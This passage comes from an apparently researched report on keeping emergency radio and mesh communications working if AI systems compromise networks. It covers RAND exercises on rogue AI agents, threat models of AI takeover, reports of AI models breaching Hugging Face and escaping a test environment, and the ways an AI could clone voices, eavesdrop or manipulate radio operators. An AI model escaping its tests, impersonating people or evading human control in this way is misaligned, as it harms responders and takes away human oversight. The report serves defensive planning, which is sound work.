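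At DEF CON, an attacker sent forged node information that changed the names people saw on their screens. Each radio could store only about 100 of the 2,000 nodes, and once it had deleted a node's record, it could accept a false identity for that node. Direct messages have their own keys, and Meshtastic found no sign that the attack had exposed them. The phone apps also kept a full list of nodes and warned users when a key changed, although the warning was not clear enough.

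Meshtastic's developers quickly fixed the bug that let a forged packet change the owner's name shown on a radio. They did not fix the underlying weakness, that channel messages were unsigned, at the time because signing every message takes up scarce airtime. An AI system that obtained the channel key from one compromised phone could therefore have posted as any member.

MeshCore gives each node its own signing key, but *MeshCore Overview*, a guide by the Australian mesh group EastMesh, lists a weakness in MeshCore's message encryption. Identical blocks of text produce identical encrypted blocks under the same key. An eavesdropper might therefore notice when a site's standard report changes, even if they can't read it.

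### The Internet Resiliency Club

Mesh networks are particularly useful to network engineers, who need to reach one another before they can start repairs. In the Rogers outage, many staff lost phone service along with the network they had to fix. Valerie Aurora, a software consultant in Amsterdam, started the Internet Resiliency Club to prepare for a similar collapse across a whole region. She got the idea from a talk by the Ukrainian internet exchange 1-IX.

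*Start your own Internet Resiliency Club*, Aurora's slides for a 2025 network operators' meeting, describes a club of people who know how to run networks. The club buys LoRa radios, batteries and solar panels in bulk and gives them to members. Members meet every couple of months and use an agreed Meshtastic channel to chat and plan meetings, so they already know how the radios work. In a collapse, they would use the same channel to find out who was available and start organizing repairs. Aurora rules out amateur radio as too expensive, time-consuming and power-hungry for volunteers.

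A basic radio costs about €20 but has no battery, while an €80 model has one that lasts about a day. Khamaisi and colleagues report that their radios used less than 0.4 watts on average, so a 20,000 mAh power bank could run one for about six days. The phone used for typing would need to be charged separately.

The main doubt about the club's plan is coverage. With a hop limit of three, a message can cross four links. Direct links reached 850 metres in Zürich, so four would cover about 3.4 kilometres, but Amsterdam is more than ten kilometres across. Rooftop relays could extend the range enough to cover the city. By the line-of-sight formula, two antennas 30 metres up could be as much as 45 kilometres apart over flat ground. A few solar-powered relays on tall buildings would probably help the club more than dozens of extra handheld radios. Members should also agree on where to meet if nobody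 answers, and write it down on paper.

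## Finding the digital dependencies an AI system could exploit

The Internet Resiliency Club would use its radios to repair a network that had stopped. Its job would be harder if an intruder controlled a network that was still running. If AI systems could read or control many of the world's networked computers, including phones, routers, mail servers and the management systems of telecom and satellite companies, people would have to coordinate a response without relying on any of those computers. The AI systems might be pursuing their own aims, or a government or criminal group might be using them. Unlike a storm, they could react to what responders do, and they might be listening.

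### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND, an American research organization, ran an exercise on a crisis of this kind with four groups of officials and analysts over two months starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, called Robot Insurgency. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security.

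In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories, for unknown reasons.

All four groups wanted to shut down selected machines, restore essential services from backup systems, and work with companies and foreign governments, including China's. Participants in only one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which would make the usual ways of coordinating unreliable. They asked for secure and trusted communications.

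The exercises are weak evidence about what an AI could do, because the designers scripted its powers. They are better evidence about planners' habits. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former government officials, yet most groups seem to have planned a response that depended on constant contact with companies and allies without asking whether the phones would work.

### When responders cut the lines themselves

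Governments might also deliberately cut off ordinary communications. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), examines three extreme measures against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. The United States could try to shut down the internet, explode nuclear weapons high above the earth to damage electronics, or release specialized AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

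The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Authorities might interfere with the routing of traffic, disable the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or disconnect major exchange points and undersea cables. Vermeer doubts that any of these would work completely, because the internet has many alternative routes and other countries control much of it. A capable AI might also use numerical addresses directly, which most people could not do, so a partial shutdown could hinder the responders more than the AI. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from infected computers and organize that work without the internet.

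If the directory were lost, services would fail gradually. Many computers keep local copies, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. Staff might see email and apps stop one by one and mistake a deliberate shutdown for a series of faults.

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) from nuclear explosions looks even less practical. Vermeer estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to strong fields would take about 150 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack and retaliate. The damage to electronics is also hard to predict. A windowless building with metal siding would cut the field inside to about a tenth of its outside strength, while long wires would collect more of the pulse's energy. A spare radio in a closed metal container, with its antenna and power cable disconnected, would therefore have a better chance of surviving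 than one attached to a 40-metre HF antenna.

The two measures would leave responders with different fallbacks. An internet shutdown would leave HF voice, handheld radios and local meshes working, but it would stop Winlink's normal route and much of Starlink's traffic. HEMP could also damage the power grid, black out HF for hours and degrade satellites over the following weeks. Planners should check each fallback against both measures.

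### How well AI systems can break into computers

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build an exploit that uses the flaw to gain access. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do both. It had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*.

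Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the two skills. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit-building, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI found less clear evidence of a leap in AI's ability to find flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organizations reported 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such searches, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl's code, which suggests that repeated searches can leave a program with fewer flaws.

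On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The designers had given the network stronger security than earlier versions had, and had not deliberately added a way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At that price, 10,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars, so cost alone would not limit an attacker to a few targets. But the test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version.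 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

AI systems have also broken into real networks. In July 2026 OpenAI said that its unreleased models had caused a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026)). Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a model escaped its test environment and found new flaws in the process. It also describes a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which human attackers left almost all the work to AI. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a commercial interest in demand for cyber defence, but OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face breach.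 Both parts of the scenario, AI acting on its own and attackers using AI, therefore have real precedents, though on a far smaller scale.

AI may make old equipment a more likely target than some of its owners assume. The Chinese company Zhipu reported that its GLM-5.3 model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including network protocols, and that some were about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)). Attackers also no longer need much skill. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a website add-on with more than 40,000 users.

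Defenders have the same tools. British government departments used advanced models to find more than 400 flaws in their own systems (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*). Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no rise by September in criminals' use of previously unknown flaws, because flaws that are years old still worked. An unpatched computer in the radio room is therefore still at risk.

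### Auditing a fallback

An auditor traces one message from sender to recipient and lists every device, account and signal it depends on. For each item, the auditor asks whether someone could read, change or disable it remotely.

Equipment that looks like plain radio may rely on the internet. Some repeaters connect to one another over the internet, so two people with handheld radios on opposite sides of a county may depend on the same routers as their email. Unplugging the internet at headquarters won't reveal this, so the auditor has to ask whoever runs the repeater. Owners may also control hilltop stations remotely to avoid traveling to them. An intruder with that access could switch the station off or transmit through it. A switch at the site can disconnect the remote control while leaving the repeater on, but someone then has to go there when it needs attention.

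A computer attached to a radio can cancel much of the radio's advantage. A laptop running VARA or JS8Call handles each message in readable form, so an intruder on the laptop could read, change or withhold it. Updates help, but Mythos Preview's record suggests that even an up-to-date operating system contains unfixed flaws. It is safer to reserve one laptop for the radio, install its software from a checked copy, and never connect it to a network again. Operators should also refuse memory sticks and attachments, which can carry malicious software to an offline computer.

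Most modern radios, even simple-looking ones, run on built-in software called firmware. Someone who breaks into the manufacturer's computers could tamper with a firmware update months before anyone needs the radio. A utility can reduce this risk by updating half its radios and waiting a few months before updating the rest. The delay leaves known flaws unfixed for longer, which is reasonable for a voice radio with no network connection but unwise for a satellite terminal.

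A cloud account is a dependency if a device won't start or accept a new user until a company's server approves it. To test for this, the auditor should start the device from fully off, with no other internet connection, and try to add a user. If that works only because the satellite company's servers responded, the auditor should list those servers as a dependency.

Encryption keys need a similar check, because a key on a phone that backs up to the cloud is exposed to anyone who controls either the phone or the cloud account. Staff can keep spare keys on paper in a sealed envelope, but a key is no longer secret once someone types it into a compromised phone.

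The audit should also cover positioning signals such as GPS, which some devices also use to set their clocks. Some clocks stay accurate for hours after losing the signal, so the auditor should disconnect the GPS antenna for a full day to see what stops working. An operator can set a laptop's clock by hand, but a satellite terminal that needs its position may have no other way to get it.

Suppose the audit finds that one engineer's laptop handles the water utility's email, manages its satellite terminal, programs its VHF radios and runs its HF modem. If an intruder has a one-in-ten chance of taking over the laptop, and can disrupt all four links from there, the chance of losing all four is at least one in ten. If the intruder instead had an independent one-in-ten chance of compromising each link, the chance of losing all four would be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A second-hand laptop for HF and a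 printed list of VHF channels would remove much of the shared dependency for a few hundred dollars.

The table runs from equipment with the fewest outside dependencies to equipment with the most.

| Equipment | Digital parts it needs | What an intruder elsewhere could do | How to reduce the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery-powered analogue voice set | None | Nothing to the set itself | Keep frequencies on paper |
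| Modern HF or VHF voice set | Firmware, and often a computer to program channels | Tamper with an update or channel list beforehand | Stagger updates and learn to enter channels by hand |
| LoRa radio and phone | Firmware, phone and stored keys | Read and send messages through the phone | Use a spare phone that stays offline |
| HF radio and laptop | Operating system, modem program and sometimes accurate time | Read, alter or hold back messages if the laptop goes online | Reserve a laptop and set its clock by hand |
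| Remotely operated repeater | Internet control link | Switch it off or transmit through it | Fit a disconnect switch and agree on a direct channel |
| Winlink by its normal route | Laptop, the gateway's internet connection and central servers | Block or alter mail at the servers | Set up radio-only pickup |
| Satellite phone | Firmware, gateway and account servers | Cut off one user or the whole service | Keep a link from another operator |
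| Cloud-managed satellite terminal | Remote updates, account, gateway, controller and positioning signals | Disable or restrict every terminal at once | Keep an unplugged spare and a radio that needs no company |

The analogue set is too slow for some jobs. A utility can use a satellite terminal for these as long as it trusts the terminal, provided that staff can still do the essential work by voice.

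### Is old radio safe because it is offline?

As many radio hobbyists say, an old analogue set cannot itself be hacked, because it has no software to alter and no connection through which an AI could reach it. To interfere with its use, an AI would need either a transmitter connected to a computer it controlled or a human helper.

With a transmitter, the AI could drown out a conversation or join it, perhaps in a cloned voice. Range limits these options more on VHF than on HF. To interfere with two handheld VHF radios in a valley, the AI would need a transmitter within line of sight, and there may be none it can control. HF signals can travel between continents, so the AI might be able to use any remotely operated HF station in the world that it could hijack, if the ionosphere supported the path.

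A person whom the AI had paid, threatened or deceived could do more, such as hand over the frequency list, replace a radio or relay false orders in a voice that everyone recognizes. RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the attacker, particularly if several people have to approve an action. If an AI had an independent one-in-five chance of persuading each of two people, it would have a one-in-25 chance of persuading both. The protection is weaker if the same lie would fool both, so the second person should check the facts separately rather than just countersign.

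The AI could also learn a great deal by listening to radio traffic. Volunteers already run internet-connected receivers around the world. Some, including the networks that tracked the solar flares of September 2017, record only certain automatic signals, but others carry voice, which AI software can transcribe. Encryption would hide the words but not the times, lengths and rough locations of transmissions. An internet shutdown would cut the AI off from many distant receivers, but not from one attached to a nearby computer it was already running on.

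It matters little if most disaster messages are overheard, but responders who announce by radio which data centre they will disconnect at two o'clock give an AI system that is listening time to move. They should make such plans face to face, or agree beforehand on a short phrase that means "start now".

An honest operator with a secure radio can still pass on a false report. If the water utility's engineer reads the tank level from a control screen and reports it to headquarters, an intruder in the control system could have falsified the number. The engineer should read the gauge on the tank and state in the report that the reading came from there.

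### If an AI could compromise everything

Some critics doubt that any of these precautions would help against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's research, points out that human attackers have already defeated many of the proposed defences. The Stuxnet malware, for example, reached computers isolated from the internet. Shielding and encryption fail if the AI can manipulate the people who use them, and a slow link may still carry enough information to do harm. A superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to guard against, and an AI that controlled drones could destroy the radio masts.

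Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence must obey physics and mathematics, though they do not promise perfect security. In their example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange messages while a superintelligent AI tries to read them. As the AI gains abilities, the pair move their keys offline, shield their equipment, adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. The pad is a random key as long as the message, and they destroy it after one use. Every possible message of that length fits the encrypted text equally well, so no amount of computing can reveal the right one.

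A one-time pad would be practical for the water utility if it encrypted only a small amount of traffic. A site that sends six 500-character reports a day needs 3,000 characters of key daily, about one printed page. The utility would need its own radio licence, since amateur rules forbid messages with hidden meanings. Encrypting by hand is slow, and most of the utility's reports don't need secrecy. The critics are right that mathematics cannot protect the people holding the key, since the AI could still steal the pages or persuade someone to photograph them.

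Their argument is a much weaker reason to do without a fallback. If an AI could compromise every radio and every person, no choice of equipment would change the outcome, so a planner's choice between a laptop and a paper list matters only in less extreme cases. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a great many possible futures lie between abundance and catastrophe, with AI incidents that do serious damage but are survivable. For example, an AI might control a country's mobile networks for three days but have few transmitters and no agents on the ground. A voice net between hospitals, power stations and network engineers could then keep people alive while the engineers rebuilt the routers from clean copies, even if the AI could have disrupted the net given another month.

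## Proving who sent a message

An AI system could join a voice net between hospitals and power stations and disrupt it by imitating an engineer everyone knows, for example to send a repair crew to the wrong substation. Operators usually recognize one another by call sign and voice. A call sign proves almost nothing, because American licence records are public and anyone can say another station's call sign into a microphone. The names that digital radios send are no more reliable unless they are authenticated with a secret key, as forged names on the DEF CON mesh showed.

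### How well people recognize cloned voices

A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service, using two recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning that some clips were synthetic. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners the same question about clips of 100 public figures, whose voices they cloned with a different service.

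| Pair of recordings | Judged the same person by the median listener (Barrington and colleagues) | Judged the same person, share of all answers (Tang and Groh) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different speakers | 11% | 26% |

Listeners in Tang and Groh's study mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker almost as often as they correctly recognized the speaker, whose real voice they rejected 31% of the time. They probably found real voices harder to match because the recordings came from different interviews and podcasts. HF radio operators have a similar problem because a voice sounds different from one day to the next.

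People do little better when they know that some voices are fake. Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 listeners to label single clips as real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, where guessing would score 50%. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 16 scam-call clips to 22 people, who labelled only 37.5% correctly. Most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI. The study was small and used stock AI voices rather than clones, but it suggests a second danger, that suspicious operators will turn away genuine callers.

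Knowing the speaker may help a listener detect a cloned voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that a clone might not fool the speaker's partner or close friends. Acquaintances are probably easier to fool. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, five of which found accuracy of 60% to 80%. In another, people who knew a professor recognized a clone of the professor's voice as fake only 37% of the time. Many operators know one another about as well as students know a lecturer.

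No one seems to have directly tested how well people detect cloned voices over radio. Neither Barrington and colleagues nor Bhatti and colleagues passed their clips through a radio or telephone channel. In the closest test in Gohsen and colleagues' review, people heard clips over a video call and were 50% to 60% accurate, but these listeners were blind or had low vision, so the result may not apply to others. An HF voice channel removes sounds above about 3 kilohertz and adds noise, which would probably hide some of the flaws that reveal a clone. Radio messages are also short, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judge longer clips more accurately.

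Software cannot dependably replace human listeners in recognizing a speaker's voice. *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* reports that cloned voices make the automatic speaker identification used in forensic laboratories much less reliable.

### Two signals that anyone could send

Machines can be even easier to fool than people. Polish trains brake automatically when their radios receive three tones in a row, a signal called radio-stop. *Remotely Stopping Polish Trains* (Schneier, 2023) quotes the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who said that "even teenagers trolling" could send the signal. He said the equipment was cheap and people had described the signal on Polish radio and train forums for years.

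Over the last weekend of August 2023, someone used the radio-stop signal to halt about 20 trains, according to The Record's *Two suspects arrested following Poland railway hack*. Railway staff also reportedly heard the Russian national anthem on their radios. On the Sunday, police arrested two Polish men in Białystok, one of them a serving police officer. Notes from Poland's *Policeman among those arrested over disruption of Poland's train system* (2023) reports that prosecutors accused them of sending the signal three times that morning. It also cites a cybersecurity website's view that the disruption was most likely a prank. Police found amateur radio equipment in one man's home, and a court ordered both men detained for three months, according to a news agency report carried by This Week in Amateur Radio.

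On the Tuesday after the arrests, unauthorized signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions*. Evidently, people other than those arrested could also send the signal. The trains' equipment could not distinguish a prank from sabotage or a real emergency.

American broadcasters have a similar weakness. They receive official warnings from FEMA over the internet, and also by listening to other stations, each of which relays alerts to the next. Coded tones at the start of a broadcast alert identify the emergency and the affected counties for the next station's equipment, but they don't prove who sent the tones.

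In 2013, viewers in several states saw an alert that the dead were rising from their graves. Carr (2026) recalls in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that attackers had reached alerting equipment through default passwords. In November 2025, hackers took over the audio of two radio stations within three days and played fake alert tones followed by a racist song. Media Confidential's *FCC Warns Stations After Two High-Profile Hacks* (2025) reports that both stations were running on backup systems. The one near Houston was using its backup transmitter site, and the one in Virginia had switched automatically to a backup audio source after its equipment detected silence. Securing the main system did not protect listeners because the backup was poorly secured.

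Similar attacks continued into 2026, according to *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026), a June order from the FCC, the American communications regulator. The order required stations to use long passwords, install security updates and restrict remote access. Stations must reject an internet alert with an invalid digital signature but may still relay one with no signature. The FCC proposed to close this gap in *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026), published for comment on 31 July.

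Checks can also block genuine signals. A false radio-stop delays passengers, but blocking a real one could kill people, so Poland's open signal was defensible while few people had transmitters. With an order to open a dam's gates, obeying a false order is more dangerous than blocking a real one. Planners should require the most proof for orders that would do the most harm if false.

### Challenge tables and one-time codes

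The simplest protection is a printed table of random letters. The water utility's headquarters prints two copies of a table with 26 lettered rows, 26 lettered columns and three random letters in each cell. It keeps one copy and gives the other to the pumping station.

1. A caller who claims to be the station's engineer asks headquarters to cut the pressure in a main.
2. Headquarters picks an unused cell and says, "Authenticate Kilo Papa."
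3. The engineer finds row K, column P, and reads out the three letters there.
4. Headquarters compares them with its own copy, and both sides cross out the cell.

An impostor without the table has one chance in 17,576 (26 × 26 × 26) of guessing the reply. A hundred guesses would raise the chance to about one in 176, so headquarters should stop after two wrong replies and try to reach the engineer over another link. Crossing out the cell matters because anyone listening has heard its contents. The engineer should challenge headquarters in the same way before acting on an unusual order.

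The reply shows that someone with the table is on the air, but it does not depend on the words of the request. Suppose the two stations cannot hear each other directly and an AI system controls the hilltop relay between them. The AI could send headquarters a false request, forward the challenge to the real engineer and use the engineer's answer to get the request approved.

One-time codes work without a challenge, so they suit one-way broadcasts at a fixed time. Both ends hold the same numbered list of random codes, and the sender adds the next one to each message. The receiver accepts only codes that come later in the list than the last one it accepted. An attacker who jammed a message but managed to hear its code could still attach that code to a false message. Phone apps can calculate one-time codes from a stored secret and the time, but this method depends on the phone and its clock.

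The FCC accepts both methods for protecting broadcasters' equipment. Its June 2026 order lets broadcasters use look-up lists or one-time codes instead of strong passwords, following guidance from NIST, the American standards agency.

### Tags and signatures

A shared-key tag authenticates a specific message. Sender and receiver hold the same secret key, and the sender's program combines it with the text to calculate a short tag. The receiver's program repeats the calculation, and if anyone has changed even one character, the tags will not match. An 8-byte tag has about 18 billion billion possible values, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the right one. The text should include a serial number and the time, or an attacker could record a genuine order and resend it later.

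Giving each pair of stations its own key can require many keys. The utility needs 50 if its 50 sites talk only to headquarters, but 1,275 (51 × 50 / 2) if any two of the 51 stations must be able to authenticate each other directly. A single key for the whole group would be simpler, but then any member, or anyone who stole the key from one, could pose as any other member.

Digital signatures avoid this by using two mathematically linked keys. The sender keeps a private key and uses it to sign. Everyone else has the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot make one. The 51 stations then need only 51 pairs of keys, and a thief who steals the pumping station's private key can pose only as the pumping station.

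Signatures are longer than tags, so they take more time to send over a slow link. At 50 bits per second, a 500-character report takes 80 seconds to send, and a round of 50 such reports takes 67 minutes.

| Added to each report | Size | Extra time per report | Extra time for 50 reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared-key tag | 8 bytes | 1.3 seconds | 1 minute |
| Compact modern signature | 64 bytes | 10 seconds | 9 minutes |
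| Older 2,048-bit signature | 256 bytes | 41 seconds | 34 minutes |
| Shortest signature in ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers | 2,420 bytes | 6.5 minutes | 5 hours 23 minutes |

The utility could put a compact signature on every report, but ML-DSA signatures would not fit into its four-hour reporting period. Where quantum computers are a threat, shared-key tags with long keys are the better choice on HF, because they are short and quantum computers are not expected to break them.

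An operator can also read a tag aloud. An 8-byte tag is 13 characters long when written in letters and digits, while a 64-byte signature is 103. The receiver must type the message exactly as the sender did, because one misheard number or extra space makes the check fail. A fixed form with numbered answers makes this much easier than free text.

Advisers to the FCC calculated that a 2,048-bit signature, sent twice for reliability, would add 8.6 seconds to an American broadcast alert. Each station that relayed the alert would have to sign it again, multiplying the delay. Stations would also need digital certificates, the files that link public keys to their owners. These usually expire after a year, and stations renew them over the internet, so a station that had been offline might reject a genuine warning.

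Signatures have caused little trouble on the internet side of the system. In the national test of October 2023, only 23 of the 20,682 participating broadcasters and cable companies reported a problem with a signature.

### Releasing the key after the message

Galileo, the European Union's satellite positioning system, broadcasts to anyone with a receiver. A secret key shared with every receiver would soon leak, and a full signature on every message would take up too much of a slow channel. Galileo's operators therefore release each key after sending the message it authenticates.

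1. A satellite sends its positioning data with a tag made from a key that receivers do not yet have.
2. The receiver stores the data and the tag.
3. More than 30 seconds later, the satellite broadcasts the key.
4. The receiver recalculates the tag. If it matches, the data came from someone who had the key before its release.

Once a key is public, anyone can make a tag with it, but by then receivers reject new data that use it. To stop forgers from inventing keys, the system generates its keys in a chain, so that a receiver can calculate every earlier key from a new one but cannot calculate the next. *Galileo's Proposed Authentication Algorithm* explains that a receiver works back along the chain until it reaches a key that carries a full signature. The satellites therefore need to send these long signatures only occasionally.

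Galileo's navigation message authentication service became operational on 24 July 2025 and was the first of its kind from any satellite positioning system, according to the European Space Agency. A receiver's owner has to install some key material once, and the satellites can broadcast later updates, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*.

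The receiver also needs an independent clock accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds (Fernandez Hernandez, *Galileo OSNMA*, 2025). Otherwise it cannot determine whether a key was still secret when the data arrived. *Practical Spoofing Attacks on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (2025) describes this reliance on timing as a possible vulnerability. A receiver that sets its clock from the signal it is checking gets much less protection.

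The utility could use the method to send orders from headquarters to all 50 sites. At 50 bits per second, an 8-byte tag and a 16-byte key take 3.8 seconds to send, compared with 10 seconds for a compact signature. But every site would have to wait for the key before acting, and somebody would have to adapt the software. For 50 sites, ordinary signatures are probably worth the extra six seconds.

| Method | What people must exchange beforehand | What a thief could do | Works without a computer? |
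| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge table | Identical printed tables | Pose as either end until both change tables | Yes |
| One-time codes | Identical numbered lists | Use any code that is still unused | Yes, if printed |
| Shared-key tag | The same secret key | Forge messages from anyone who shares the key | No |
| Digital signature | A genuine copy of each sender's public key | With the private key, pose as its owner until receivers stop accepting it | No |
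| Delayed key release | A genuine public key or similar starting value, and accurate clocks | With the unreleased keys, pose as the broadcaster | No |

The utility could sensibly use a separate paper table for each site's voice traffic and compact signatures for data. All five methods can show only that a message came from someone who holds the key. They can't show that the message is accurate, so an honest engineer's misreading of a gauge would still pass every check.

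### What amateur radio rules allow

American amateur radio operators may not send "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning". The FCC's *In the Matter of Don Rolph* (2013) explains that international radio regulations contain almost the same ban for contacts between amateurs in different countries.

The rule forbids encrypting "Tank at 40%" into characters that outsiders cannot read. A signature leaves the message readable and adds characters that show where it came from. The wording therefore seems to permit signatures, as well as tags and challenge replies, because their purpose is to prove something rather than hide it. However, the 2013 ruling doesn't discuss signatures, so a group planning to use them should publish its method and public keys and ask its own regulator. A prearranged phrase that secretly means "disconnect the data centre now" does obscure its meaning,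 so it belongs on a government or business channel.

The ruling came after Don Rolph, an amateur radio operator in Massachusetts, asked the FCC to allow encryption in emergencies and training. Rolph argued that agencies needed to protect medical details and other sensitive information, and that the ban had damaged their relations with volunteers. One supporter said talks about providing backup communications for a city's hospital had broken down over the issue. The petition drew more than 300 comments, twice as many against it as for it.

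ARRL replied that it knew of no agency that avoided amateurs because of the ban on encryption. Other opponents said encryption would prevent stations from working together. The FCC dismissed the petition, noting that almost no public safety agencies had supported it and that relief organizations had channels in other radio services. The FCC's main reason was that amateurs police their own bands and have to understand what they hear to notice business use and other rule violations.

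The dispute resurfaced in 2019, when New York University asked the FCC to declare that the ban also covers messages that others cannot readily decode off the air. The petition mentioned Winlink, according to ARRL's *FCC Asked to Clarify Amateur Rules Governing Encrypted or Encoded Messages* (2019). NYU WIRELESS, a research centre at the university, says its founder considered such messages a danger to national security. ARRL called the proposed wording vague and warned that it could weaken the ban. It also repeated its opposition to encryption, even in emergencies.

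AI strengthens the arguments both for and against encrypting amateur radio. Software can now transcribe every medical message it receives, so unencrypted messages put patients' privacy at greater risk than they did in 2013. But an open channel also lets local listeners correct a cloned voice that reports a bridge is out when they can see it standing. Much depends on whether users have another channel. A hospital can get its own radio licence and encrypt messages sent under it. A village clinic that relies on a neighbour's amateur radio cannot encrypt, but it can ask for insulin without naming the patient.

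### Exchanging keys before the crisis

A signature proves who sent a message only if the receiver checks it with the sender's real public key. Suppose headquarters waits until the crisis to email its public key to the pumping station, and an intruder already controls the mail server. The intruder can replace that key with their own and do the same to the key in the station's reply. They can then alter and re-sign any message that passes through the server, and the signatures will appear valid on both laptops. Comparing keys by phone doesn't help if the intruder also controls the phone network and can clone the engineer's voice.

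The two sides therefore have to meet beforehand, as CATALINK's designers plan for governments to do. The utility's engineers could bring their offline radio laptops to a yearly meeting. Each laptop would generate a private key that never leaves it. A typical public key is 32 bytes long, which is 52 characters when written as letters and digits. Staff could print it and type it into the other laptops in a few minutes instead of using a memory stick.

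Staff should generate the letters in a paper table with dice or an offline computer, because letters that people make up are easier to guess. They should also use an offline printer, because many office printers store copies of what they print. Nobody should photograph the table, since a phone may back up the picture to the cloud.

Each site also needs a spare table in a sealed envelope. If a table goes missing, headquarters tells the site to open the spare, and the two use it to challenge each other. A thief with only the old table cannot answer. For signatures, headquarters can keep a second private key in a safe and use it only to sign notices that a stolen key is no longer valid. Someone should check expiry dates at every meeting so that no key expires during an outage.

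Helpers who arrive during the disaster will have missed the meeting. Headquarters can check their identity at the door and either give them a table or sign their public key so that the other sites will accept it. This shows which table or key is in use but not who is using it, as with the registered Starlink terminals in Ukraine. Headquarters should therefore issue each helper a separate table or key and cancel it when the helper leaves.

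## Coping with jamming and floods of false messages

A helper with a valid authentication table can prove who is calling, but the table can't ensure that the call gets through or that the report is true. Even when every key is genuine, an attacker can jam the channel so that nothing arrives, flood it with so much traffic that real messages wait too long, or give an honest operator a false report, which the operator authenticates correctly and passes on.

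### Why flooding costs more by radio

Sending a false message over a radio channel requires a transmitter in range, electricity to run it and airtime, whereas someone with an internet connection can send a million emails to another continent at almost no cost.

However, a slow channel has little airtime to spare. At 50 bits per second, the water utility's reports occupy its HF link for 67 minutes of every four hours, which leaves 173 minutes free. A false report of the same length takes 80 seconds, so 130 of them would fill the remaining time. An AI system could write that many in a few minutes, but sending them by radio would take almost three hours, which would give searchers time to find the transmitter.

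Searchers locate a transmitter by direction finding. One searcher turns a directional antenna until the signal is strongest and draws a line on a map along that bearing. Another does the same from a different place, and the transmitter should be near the point where the lines cross. A 5-degree error shifts a line by about 900 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres but only 90 metres at one kilometre, so the searchers move closer and repeat. For an HF signal from 1,000 kilometres away, the same error shifts the line by nearly 90 kilometres, and the ionosphere may also bend the signal sideways.

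If an AI system has hijacked a remotely operated station, the bearings lead to an innocent owner, who can unplug the station. Volunteers should give their bearings to the regulator or the police and not approach the site.

| Link | Where a jammer has to be | How easily false messages fill the link | How well searchers can locate the transmitter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
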